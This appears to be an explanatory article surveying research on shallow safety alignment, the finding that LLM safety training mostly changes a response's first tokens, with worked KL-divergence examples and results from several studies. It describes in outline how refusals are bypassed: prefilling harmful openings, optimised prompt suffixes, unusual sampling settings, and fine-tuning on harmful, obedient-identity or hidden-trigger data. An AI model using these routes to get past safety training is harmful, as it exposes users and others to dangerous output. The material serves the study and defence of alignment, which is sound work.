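# Shallow safety alignment: the evidence that safety training mainly changes the first tokens of a response

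## What shallow safety alignment means

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. Shallow safety alignment is the hypothesis that this training mainly changes the first few words of a model's response and leaves the rest close to what the model would have written without it. Qi, Panda and colleagues introduced the name in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). Such a model looks safe in ordinary use because it opens with a refusal and the rest of the refusal follows, but it may comply with a harmful request if its response opens in some other way.

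### How a model writes, and what training changes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes in the user's request and whatever it has already written, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model does not go back and revise, so an early token affects everything after it. The probability of a whole response is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

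A base model has been through only pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training as an assistant, treats the same text as a question. It also names Bush, but then adds his dates in office and stops.

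Developers do most of this further training with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations, so that the model imitates good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects people's choices between pairs of answers, trains a second model on those choices to score answers, and adjusts the language model to score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the scoring model and uses the choices directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. When the training examples include harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. The result is an aligned model, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes as one that follows instructions across a wide range of tasks but refuses requests that break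 its developer's safety policies.

### Measuring the change

To see what training did, researchers show a base model and its aligned version the same text and compare their next-token distributions. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln [ P(token) / Q(token) ],

where the sum runs over every token. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

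A two-token vocabulary can show how the divergence between an aligned model and its base model changes over a response. Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and "I cannot" counts as a single token. At the start of the response, the aligned model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), which is 2.139 − 0.145, or about 1.99 nats. Further into the response, the two models choose between a different pair of tokens and give them nearly the same probabilities, so the divergence is close to zero.

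| Position | Aligned model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.90 | about 1.99 nats |
| A later token | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | about 0.005 nats |

The gap at the first token is roughly four hundred times the gap at the later token. In shallow alignment, a plot of divergence against token position typically starts high and drops like this.

Each value in such a plot depends on the preceding text, which is the same for both models, whether or not either would have written it. A low value in the middle of a harmful answer means that the models would continue that answer in much the same way, not that the aligned model would have reached that point by itself. The value also depends on the order of the two distributions. Measured from the base model's side, the first-token gap in the example is 2.38 nats.

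KL divergence also doesn't show which of two distributions is safer, as Qi and colleagues point out. If a base model is evenly split between refusing and complying, an aligned model that refuses 90 percent of the time and one that complies 90 percent of the time are both 0.37 nats away from it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at the tokens of an unsafe answer. At each position, it takes the logarithm of the unaligned model's probability for the unsafe token and subtracts the logarithm of the aligned model's. A positive result means that the aligned model suppresses the token. "Sure" in the example above would score 2.89.

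KL divergence is used during training as well as after it. In the RLHF objective as Rafailov and colleagues write it, the reward is the model's score minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text on which the scores are accurate. It also penalizes every departure from the fine-tuned model, so Qi and colleagues describe safety training as using most of a KL "budget" on the first tokens.

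### Shallow and deep

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it adapts the base model's distribution primarily over the first few output tokens to induce a basic refusal. Changing these tokens can be enough because, in the ordinary text the base model learned from, a sentence that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to help with it. Safety training therefore only has to make a refusal prefix (a stock opening such as "I cannot") likely, and the model can complete the refusal using patterns learned in pretraining.

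In their limiting case, training lowers the probability of the first token of one particular harmful answer to a harmful request to 0 and changes nothing else. The rest of the answer still follows that token with probability 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so anyone sampling the model's responses would never see it, and the training would look completely successful. But if something else puts the first token in place, the model will produce the rest with certainty. The simplest way to do this is prefilling, which means fixing the first tokens of a response and letting the model continue from them. No real model is this extreme, but prefilling experiments show that some have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

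The alternative is deep safety alignment, in which Qi and colleagues want the rest of a harmful answer to stay improbable after any number of its tokens, or at least after a large number. A model that has begun a harmful response could then still switch to a refusal. If a harmful answer is 100 tokens long and the model has a 5 percent chance of switching to a refusal at each token after the first, it would complete the answer only about 0.6 percent of the time, even with the first token supplied. It might still produce something harmful before it stopped.

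*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loose terms "primarily" and "first few" with two conditions. Up to some early position, the aligned model's next-token distribution must closely match the responses in the safety training data. Beyond some later position, it must lie within a small distance of the base model's. The definition does not constrain the distribution between the two positions. Under this definition, a shallowly aligned model should continue harmfully if given a harmful opening that extends past the later position. However, the definition sets no upper limit on the later position, so deciding whether a given model is shallow still requires judgement.

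In practice, shallowness comes in degrees. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* applied its measure of suppression to positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, well past any refusal prefix. The baseline models averaged 3.3, and models trained with the paper's method averaged 9.0. If the measure uses natural logarithms, even in the baseline models a typical unsafe token at these positions was about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model.

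Depth here is measured in tokens along the response, not in layers of the network. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that safety could be deep in other senses, for instance by surviving later training on new data.

### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a broader claim that had little to do with safety, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43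 percent of cases.

Safety was a small part of that experiment. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malevolent. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The hypothesis also doesn't cover where the effects of alignment appear in a response.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues added that element. They regarded the LIMA result as indirect support and looked for direct evidence. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), they compared base and aligned models token by token on general requests and found that the differences were few, mostly stylistic and larger near the start. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2025, first posted in 2024), Zhao, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on malicious questions, but between a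 safe model and a copy retrained to comply rather than a base model. Qi and colleagues again compared against a base model, used harmful requests throughout, named the pattern and linked it to a range of known attacks. They cite Lin's and Zhao's groups for similar observations and present their own results as supporting evidence for the hypothesis in *LIMA*. Zhao and colleagues credit both Lin and Qi in the published version of their paper.

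The parent hypothesis has since drawn criticism. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the LIMA and Lin experiments show only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, not that alignment itself is superficial. Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems now teaches base models to reason at length and raises their scores on many reasoning tests. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), attribute much of the disagreement to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They sort the arguments for the hypothesis into three kinds: adaptation needs little data, it changes few parameters, or it needs only a good prompt and no parameter changes. They propose instead to measure the length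 of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

Little of this bears on refusals, so the claim that safety alignment is shallow needs separate evidence. A model could learn a great deal of mathematics after pretraining, and its safety could still depend on the first few tokens of each response. Alignment could also be superficial in Vergara-Browne's sense, meaning that it requires very little added information, and still affect every token of a response equally.

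### Three claims that need separate evidence

The literature on shallow safety alignment contains three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Researchers now often state the idea as settled, however. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, describes current safety alignment as "known to be shallow" and says that certain attacks exploit this.

Lin and colleagues found that alignment in general changes few tokens, and that those are mostly stylistic. The changed tokens don't all come early in a response. They include the beginning of "Remember", which introduces a reminder to the user at the end of an answer. The boundary of style is also unclear, because Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers as stylistic. The word "cannot" at the start of a response may look like a stylistic change, but whether the user gets any help can depend on it.

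In the strict sense, shallow safety alignment is the narrower claim that safety training mainly changes the early tokens. Testing this claim requires harmful requests and measurements taken within harmful answers, which an aligned model seldom produces without help. Two models that finish a refusal in nearly the same way may still differ in how they would finish a set of dangerous instructions. It is also unclear whether a token's position is what matters. Young proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (2026) that the training signal concentrates on the positions that determine whether a response is harmful, and those need not be the first few.

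The final claim is that this concentration causes known weaknesses. Qi and colleagues list four: response openings that someone else supplies, inputs optimised to draw out a compliant opening, unusual settings for sampling tokens, and brief further training on harmful examples. They acknowledge that shallowness does not explain every vulnerability. A plot of KL divergence cannot establish the causal claim, because a model's alignment could be shallow and the model easy to attack for unrelated reasons. Testing the claim requires an experiment that makes a model's alignment deeper, holds the rest of its training as constant as possible, and checks whether the attacks then fail more often. The comparison model must also see just as many refusals, because the extra training might help simply by showing the model more of them.

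## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Most comparisons of this kind follow a method that Lin and colleagues used in 2023. They had an aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, respond to an instruction by always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the response, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7B, the instruction and the response so far, then checked where the aligned model's chosen token ranked among the base model's next-token probabilities. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

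Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were either unshifted or marginal. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They report that 5 to 7 percent of tokens were shifted across the three pairs, slightly below the 7.8 percent that their first figures imply. Many of the shifted tokens open a response or link its parts, such as "Hello", "Thank", "Here" and "However". Others belong to refusals, such as "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "apologize". Factual content was mostly unshifted. In one response about a dog breed, for example, "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were at unshifted positions.

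The shifts were also larger near the start. KL divergence fell as responses went on, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions was better than five.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. A token can rank first in both models with a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other. The base model is also more likely to agree because, at every step, it is continuing text that the aligned model wrote. At a rate of 5 to 7 percent, a 300-token response contains 15 to 21 shifted tokens, and a base model writing alone could diverge from the aligned response at any of them.

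The comparison also provides almost no evidence about how an aligned model continues a harmful response. Only 200 of the 1,000 instructions were malicious or written to provoke harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to those received a perfect average score for safety, so the comparison covers how a base model continues safe responses.

### Replacing training with a prompt

If training mostly teaches style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens for base models. It contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example questions with carefully styled answers. In one example, a user wants to hurt a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

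GPT-4 graded the responses to the 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the responses to the other 200 for safety. Both used a scale from 1 to 5. The average in the table covers all six qualities.

| Model | Base model, plain template: average / safety | Base model with URIAL: average / safety | Aligned version: average / safety |
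|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |

The jump in safety is the most striking result. Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety with only one example in the prompt, a question about renewable energy, so the written instructions probably accounted for most of the improvement. The smaller Llama-2-7B needed eight examples to reach 4.97. Base models can evidently respond safely to direct malicious requests without changes to their parameters. But these short tests only checked whether a model refuses when asked plainly, so a model could pass them whether its safety was shallow or deep.

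The broader claim that a few examples can replace training held up less well on other models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Hao Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. In the first turn, base models with URIAL beat their official aligned versions only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 with URIAL, while its aligned version scored 8.96. The gaps were much wider in the second turn, where the base version of GPT-4 scored 5.04 with URIAL and the released GPT-4 scored 9.03.

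Some of URIAL's success also came from its sampling settings. With the same settings but no prompt, the second version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, against 7.00 with URIAL. Adding more good examples helped, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned version's 7.73. These results don't contradict the safety scores, because MT-Bench doesn't test refusals, but they do suggest that alignment as a whole involves more than a style that a base model can copy from a page of examples.

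### Comparisons on harmful answers

Xuandong Zhao and colleagues compared a safe model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with an unsafe copy that they had trained further until it answered over 95 percent of malicious questions. They gave both models malicious questions from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and general questions from another dataset. The unsafe model chose every token of each answer, up to a limit of 256, and at each step the researchers measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

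Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence was high at first and then declined. The two models' ten most probable tokens overlapped by about 50 percent at the start and by over 60 percent later. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safe model is likely to continue a harmful answer once the response contains the start of one. But at 60 percent overlap, four of the ten tokens still differ, and the measure doesn't reflect how probable each token is.

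They also found that the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat diverged more from the unsafe 7B model than the safe 7B model did, and interpreted this as better resistance to harmful input. The greater divergence may instead come from the difference in size, since a 13B model and a 7B model would differ on many tokens even if neither had been trained on harmful questions.

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark covering 11 kinds of harmful use, with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. They ran the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on these answers and averaged the KL divergence between each pair's next-token predictions at each position. For both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, the measurements cover parts of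 a harmful answer that an aligned model would rarely get to by itself.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small model already trained to reason, with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its prompt. On 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Some tokens also had far higher divergence than their position alone would predict, including "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and formatting marks such as the asterisks used for bold text.

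| Study | Models compared | Text that both models continue |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Base and aligned | The aligned model's own responses, mostly to ordinary instructions |
| Xuandong Zhao and colleagues | Aligned, and a copy retrained to comply | The retrained copy's answers to malicious and general questions |
| Qi and colleagues | Base and aligned | Harmful answers from a third model |
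| Fu and colleagues | One model, with and without safety instructions | The uninstructed model's responses to harmful requests |

Only Qi and colleagues measured what safety training changed within harmful answers, and the training they studied also taught the models to behave as assistants. Zhao and colleagues measured what a short course of harmful training undid, which may not be everything the original safety training did. Fu and colleagues compared two copies with identical parameters, so the copies did not differ in training, but the divergence between them was still concentrated at the start.

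### How much a falling curve proves

Divergence also falls after the start of responses to harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues plotted it for both general and malicious questions and describe the same decline. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of log 2. It was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other. On average, it was highest near the beginning of a response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end.

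None of that involved refusing, and the changes weren't superficial either. When the team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices, the base model's scores rose towards the trained model's. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses, the trained model's scores fell to the base model's level. A low share of changed tokens is therefore poor evidence that a change is unimportant, which weakens Lin and colleagues' argument that the changes are superficial because they affect few tokens.

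Divergence also depends on the kind of training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same base model raised divergence across the whole response, though still most at the start. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning moved Qwen3-14B less from its starting point than supervised fine-tuning did.

Another difficulty is that models tend to have fewer plausible next tokens as a text grows. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. This is effectively the number of tokens the model is choosing among, so a model choosing evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4. Alignment could cut the branching factor at the start of a response from about 12 to 1.2. But in most of their tests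 on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, it also fell as the response went on, in both base and aligned models. After substituting different preceding text in an experiment, they attributed this decline largely to the model's conditioning on its own output, separately from alignment.

Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that base models gave to each actual next token. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, in both the refusals and the harmful answers.

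A KL curve can fall just because the base model becomes more confident in the next harmful token as the response goes on. Suppose safety training divides the odds of that token by five at every position. Early in the response, where the base model gives the token a probability of 0.5, the aligned model gives it about 0.17, and the divergence is 0.24 nats. Later, where the base model gives it 0.99, the aligned model gives it about 0.95, and the divergence is 0.04 nats. The divergence falls to about a sixth of its starting value even though training changed the odds by the same factor at both positions.

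So a falling curve doesn't establish that training acted mainly on the early tokens, though it is better evidence about how the model behaves. In the example, the aligned model would still write the later harmful token 95 percent of the time, which is a weakness however the training was distributed across tokens. Narrowing also can't fully explain the published curves. Lyu and colleagues treat an average probability of about 0.5 for the exact next token as high in open-ended text, and at that level training could still change the distribution substantially.

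Some models have quite different curves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied a version of Lin and colleagues' method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They counted how often a smaller model's top choice differed from the token the large model had written. Mismatches between an ordinary assistant and its base model became rarer later in the response, as Lin and colleagues had found. Mismatches between the reasoning model and Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to around 20 percent, then rose to about 30 percent. Many came at the beginnings of sentences, with words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The difference in size doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a 1.5B model with similar reasoning training matched the large model closely from the start.

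Safety training can also produce other patterns of divergence. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses on safety data and very low on general data. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. Divergence between this aligned model and an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded.

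High divergence late in a response doesn't guarantee safety, however, because KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change. In *ShallowDefend*, for example, the unaligned model also stayed far from the base model throughout the response, mostly because their formats differed. The base model began answering at once, while the aligned and unaligned models both started with an assessment. When further training raised divergence later in the response, Qi and colleagues ran attacks on the model before concluding that it was safer.

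### Is safety a matter of style?

Later researchers have tested the style account more directly by limiting what training can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues froze all of a base model except its final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token, and trained that layer to imitate the aligned model's probabilities. They reasoned that this change can restyle the output but cannot alter how the model relates one part of a text to another, so they counted whatever it achieves as superficial.

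On AdvBench, the new layer lowered Llama-2-7B's average harm score from 3.84 to 1.00, the same as the fully aligned model's. On GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 3.7 to 14.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the fully aligned model. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, the layer recovered 58 percent of the gain from full alignment in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain on a test of truthfulness. In one worked example, the modified base model set out its steps just as the aligned model did but added up the numbers incorrectly.

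The results partly fit the KL curves. With the new layer in place, divergence from the aligned model dropped almost to zero over roughly the first 10 tokens, but a gap remained at later tokens. However, the final layer operates at every position, so a change confined to that layer may still affect tokens throughout the response. The AdvBench questions were also plain requests, so the perfect score does not show what the modified model would do after a harmful opening.

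Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task, which avoids the question of what counts as style. No one can compute that program's length exactly, so they build working programs and use the length of the shortest one as an upper limit. They did this for mathematics, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B.

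Short programs were enough for some strong results, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained often took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After further training, much shorter programs reached the same level. On this measure, pretraining makes the abilities available and later training makes them far easier to reach, so it is hard to describe later training as only a change of format. The tasks did not include refusal.

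In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful questions. At every position, they subtracted the base model's probability for each token in the vocabulary from the aligned model's, then averaged these differences over all positions and responses to give each token a single score. Unlike KL divergence, this score can be positive or negative, so it distinguishes tokens that alignment made more likely from those it made less likely. They called the 50 highest-scoring tokens "safety tokens". The top ten include "cannot", but also "I", "or", "but" and a comma.

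They then changed the probabilities of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and gave it harmful requests from another benchmark. The attack success rate was 33.5 percent without any change. Making the 50 tokens more likely reduced it to 0.5 percent, while making random tokens more likely resulted in a rate of 35.0 percent. Blocking the 50 tokens raised it to 41.5 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for blocking random tokens.

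Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on a small set of tokens. The boosting result supports this conclusion, although a model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" at every step may also refuse harmless requests. The blocking result is weaker evidence. With all 50 tokens blocked, the attack success rate rose by only 8 percentage points, so the model must have had other ways to avoid harmful answers. The scores are averages over whole responses, so they identify which words alignment favours but don't show that those words have to come first.

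## Experiments on opening tokens and on training

Qi and colleagues tested how much the start of a response affects the rest. They gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, started each response with a refusal prefix and let the models continue. GPT-4 rated the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only responses rated 5 counted as harmful.

With no prefix, 68.6 percent of the base Llama model's responses and 85.4 percent of the base Gemma model's were harmful. Starting responses with "I cannot" reduced those figures to 16.4 and 8.7 percent, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced them to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The aligned version of Gemma, writing its own openings, gave harmful responses 2.1 percent of the time, so the five-word prefix made the base model look at least as safe. "I apologize" alone, which doesn't state a refusal, was less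 effective than the full phrase, and about 14 percent of each base model's responses were still harmful.

On the same instructions, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a model could pass an ordinary safety test just because its training made these refusal openings likely, but it doesn't establish that Meta's or Google's training did nothing more.

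The reverse experiment comes closer to testing that. Qi and colleagues used prefilling to start Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers. Without prefilling, none of its responses were harmful. The harmful share was 42.1 percent with 5 prefilled tokens, 57.0 percent with 40, and about 48 percent with 80 or 160.

Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the shallow account predicts. But the model still stopped short of a fully harmful response in more than 40 percent of cases, even when its response began with 40 harmful tokens. If training had changed only the opening, the model should have been about as harmful after that point as the base model, which gave harmful responses 68.6 percent of the time without any harmful tokens supplied. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety therefore seems to be weak beyond the opening rather than absent.

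### Other ways to reach a harmful opening

A model that almost always refuses harmful requests can also start a response without refusing by chance, because models usually pick tokens at random. If this happens in 5 percent of attempts, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Unusual sampling settings can make rare openings more common. In a test that varied these settings and kept the most harmful response to each request, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 54.9 percent on HEx-PHI and 84.3 percent on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. These rates aren't comparable with the prefilling results because they reflect the worst of many attempts.

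Optimized prompts work less directly. An automated search looks for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. The search usually aims only to make a compliant opening probable. The attack still succeeded on 36.5 percent of HEx-PHI requests and 65.6 percent of AdvBench requests, averaged over the three most successful of ten runs. If later tokens had strong protection of their own, the model would often begin to comply and then refuse.

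Both results fit the shallow account, but neither rules out other explanations. For example, added text might make it harder for the model to recognize that a request is harmful, which would weaken the safety of even a deeply aligned model.

Xuandong Zhao and colleagues found that small unsafe models could steer larger safe ones into giving harmful answers. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that prefilling affected all 50 open-weight models they tested, although some reasoning models were more resistant.

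Closed models run on the developer's servers, so users can prefill responses only if the developer allows it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still presented prefilling as a useful way to control format and skip preambles. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject prefilled responses, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says those two models also reject them. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects custom sampling settings, and Fable 5.2 restricts them. Rejecting prefilled responses blocks the most direct way of supplying an opening, but it doesn't change how a model would continue from one. It also prevents outside researchers from running the prefilling test on these models.

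### How further training removes refusals

Developers often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and fine-tuning on harmful examples can quickly remove the model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on such examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two parameter updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

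The team looked at which tokens contributed most to these updates. At each position, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's next token. If an aligned model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.01 and a later word a probability of 0.8, the losses are 4.6 and 0.22. Tokens with high loss generally have a larger gradient norm, which measures how strongly they affect the update to the model's parameters. Both loss and gradient norm were much higher over the first few tokens of the harmful examples than over later ones. After a few updates, the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original aligned model was also largest at the first tokens.

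This is some evidence that the alignment is shallow. A deeply aligned model would also assign low probability to the later tokens of a harmful answer, so its losses would stay high further into the answer. But fine-tuning the model on harmless data for summarizing conversations and writing database queries also produced large early gradients, so part of the pattern has nothing to do with harmful content.

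The harmless data also made the model less safe. After ten updates, the rate of harmful responses had risen to 13.6 percent with the database task and 22.1 percent with the summaries. After more than 600 updates, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9 and 25.5 percent, so nearly all of the increase came in the first ten. Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model tends to begin helpful responses with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples go straight to the answer. Correcting that mismatch takes large updates at the opening tokens, which may also weaken refusals.

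Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Making the first ten updates smaller, with no other change, cut the final rate from 15.4 to 3.3 percent for the database task and from 23.4 to 3.8 percent for the summaries. With harmful examples, the rate barely changed, from 88.9 to 89.4 percent.

### Protecting the first five tokens

If fine-tuning does its damage mainly at the opening, holding the opening in place should prevent much of it. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that does this with a separate constraint at each position. Let rₜ be the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the training token at position t, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gives it. The loss is

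−Σ (2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln rₜ),

where the sum runs over positions, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint.

The effect is easier to see in the gradient. The objective multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight,

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so rₜ and the weight are both 1 and training proceeds as usual. The weight shrinks as the model makes a training token more likely than the aligned model did, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is large. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times more likely than it was under the aligned model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning the body of an answer, but its openings can't move far from the original ones.

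They tested the constraint on Llama-2-7B-Chat and the aligned Gemma-1.1-7B, using three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. One used plain harmful examples, one taught the model to see itself as completely obedient, and one taught it to comply with harmful requests only when a hidden trigger was present. They also fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to see whether the constraint interfered with useful learning.

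| Fine-tuning data and measure | Llama: ordinary / constrained | Gemma: ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, harmful responses | 88.9% / 4.6% | 81.6% / 1.9% |
| Obedient identity, harmful responses | 79.5% / 8.1% | 83.6% / 9.1% |
| Hidden trigger present, harmful responses | 90.9% / 10.9% | 82.3% / 1.9% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 41.7% / 37.4% | 63.3% / 63.6% |

The largest loss was in Llama's mathematics score. Llama scored 25.5 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement. Gemma lost nothing on GSM8K. On the summaries and the database task, neither model lost more than 1.6 points.

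A comparison with uniform constraints gives better evidence about position. With βₜ at 0.1 for every token, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful responses to 86.2 percent, almost as high as ordinary fine-tuning did. Strengthening the constraint on only the first five tokens reduced the rate to 4.6 percent. A uniform value of 2 reduced it further, to 0.5 percent, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1 percent. A uniform value of 0.5 gave 7.2 percent harmful responses and 34.8 percent accuracy on GSM8K, both slightly worse than with the stronger constraint on early tokens.

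Protecting the first five tokens is enough to preserve most refusals when the model writes its own response. No version of the experiment protected only later tokens, so it is unknown whether that would have the same effect. The experiment also doesn't show that the protected model would resist prefilling, since its safety still depends on the opening tokens.

The constraint depends on the slow start described above, because every weight begins at 1 and the first updates can do damage before the constraint takes hold. Without the slow start, the constrained Llama model reached 29.1 percent after training on harmful examples and 69.6 percent after the obedient-identity training. The method also works only if the developer controls the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the model's parameters can train it with an ordinary objective instead.

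### Teaching a model to turn back

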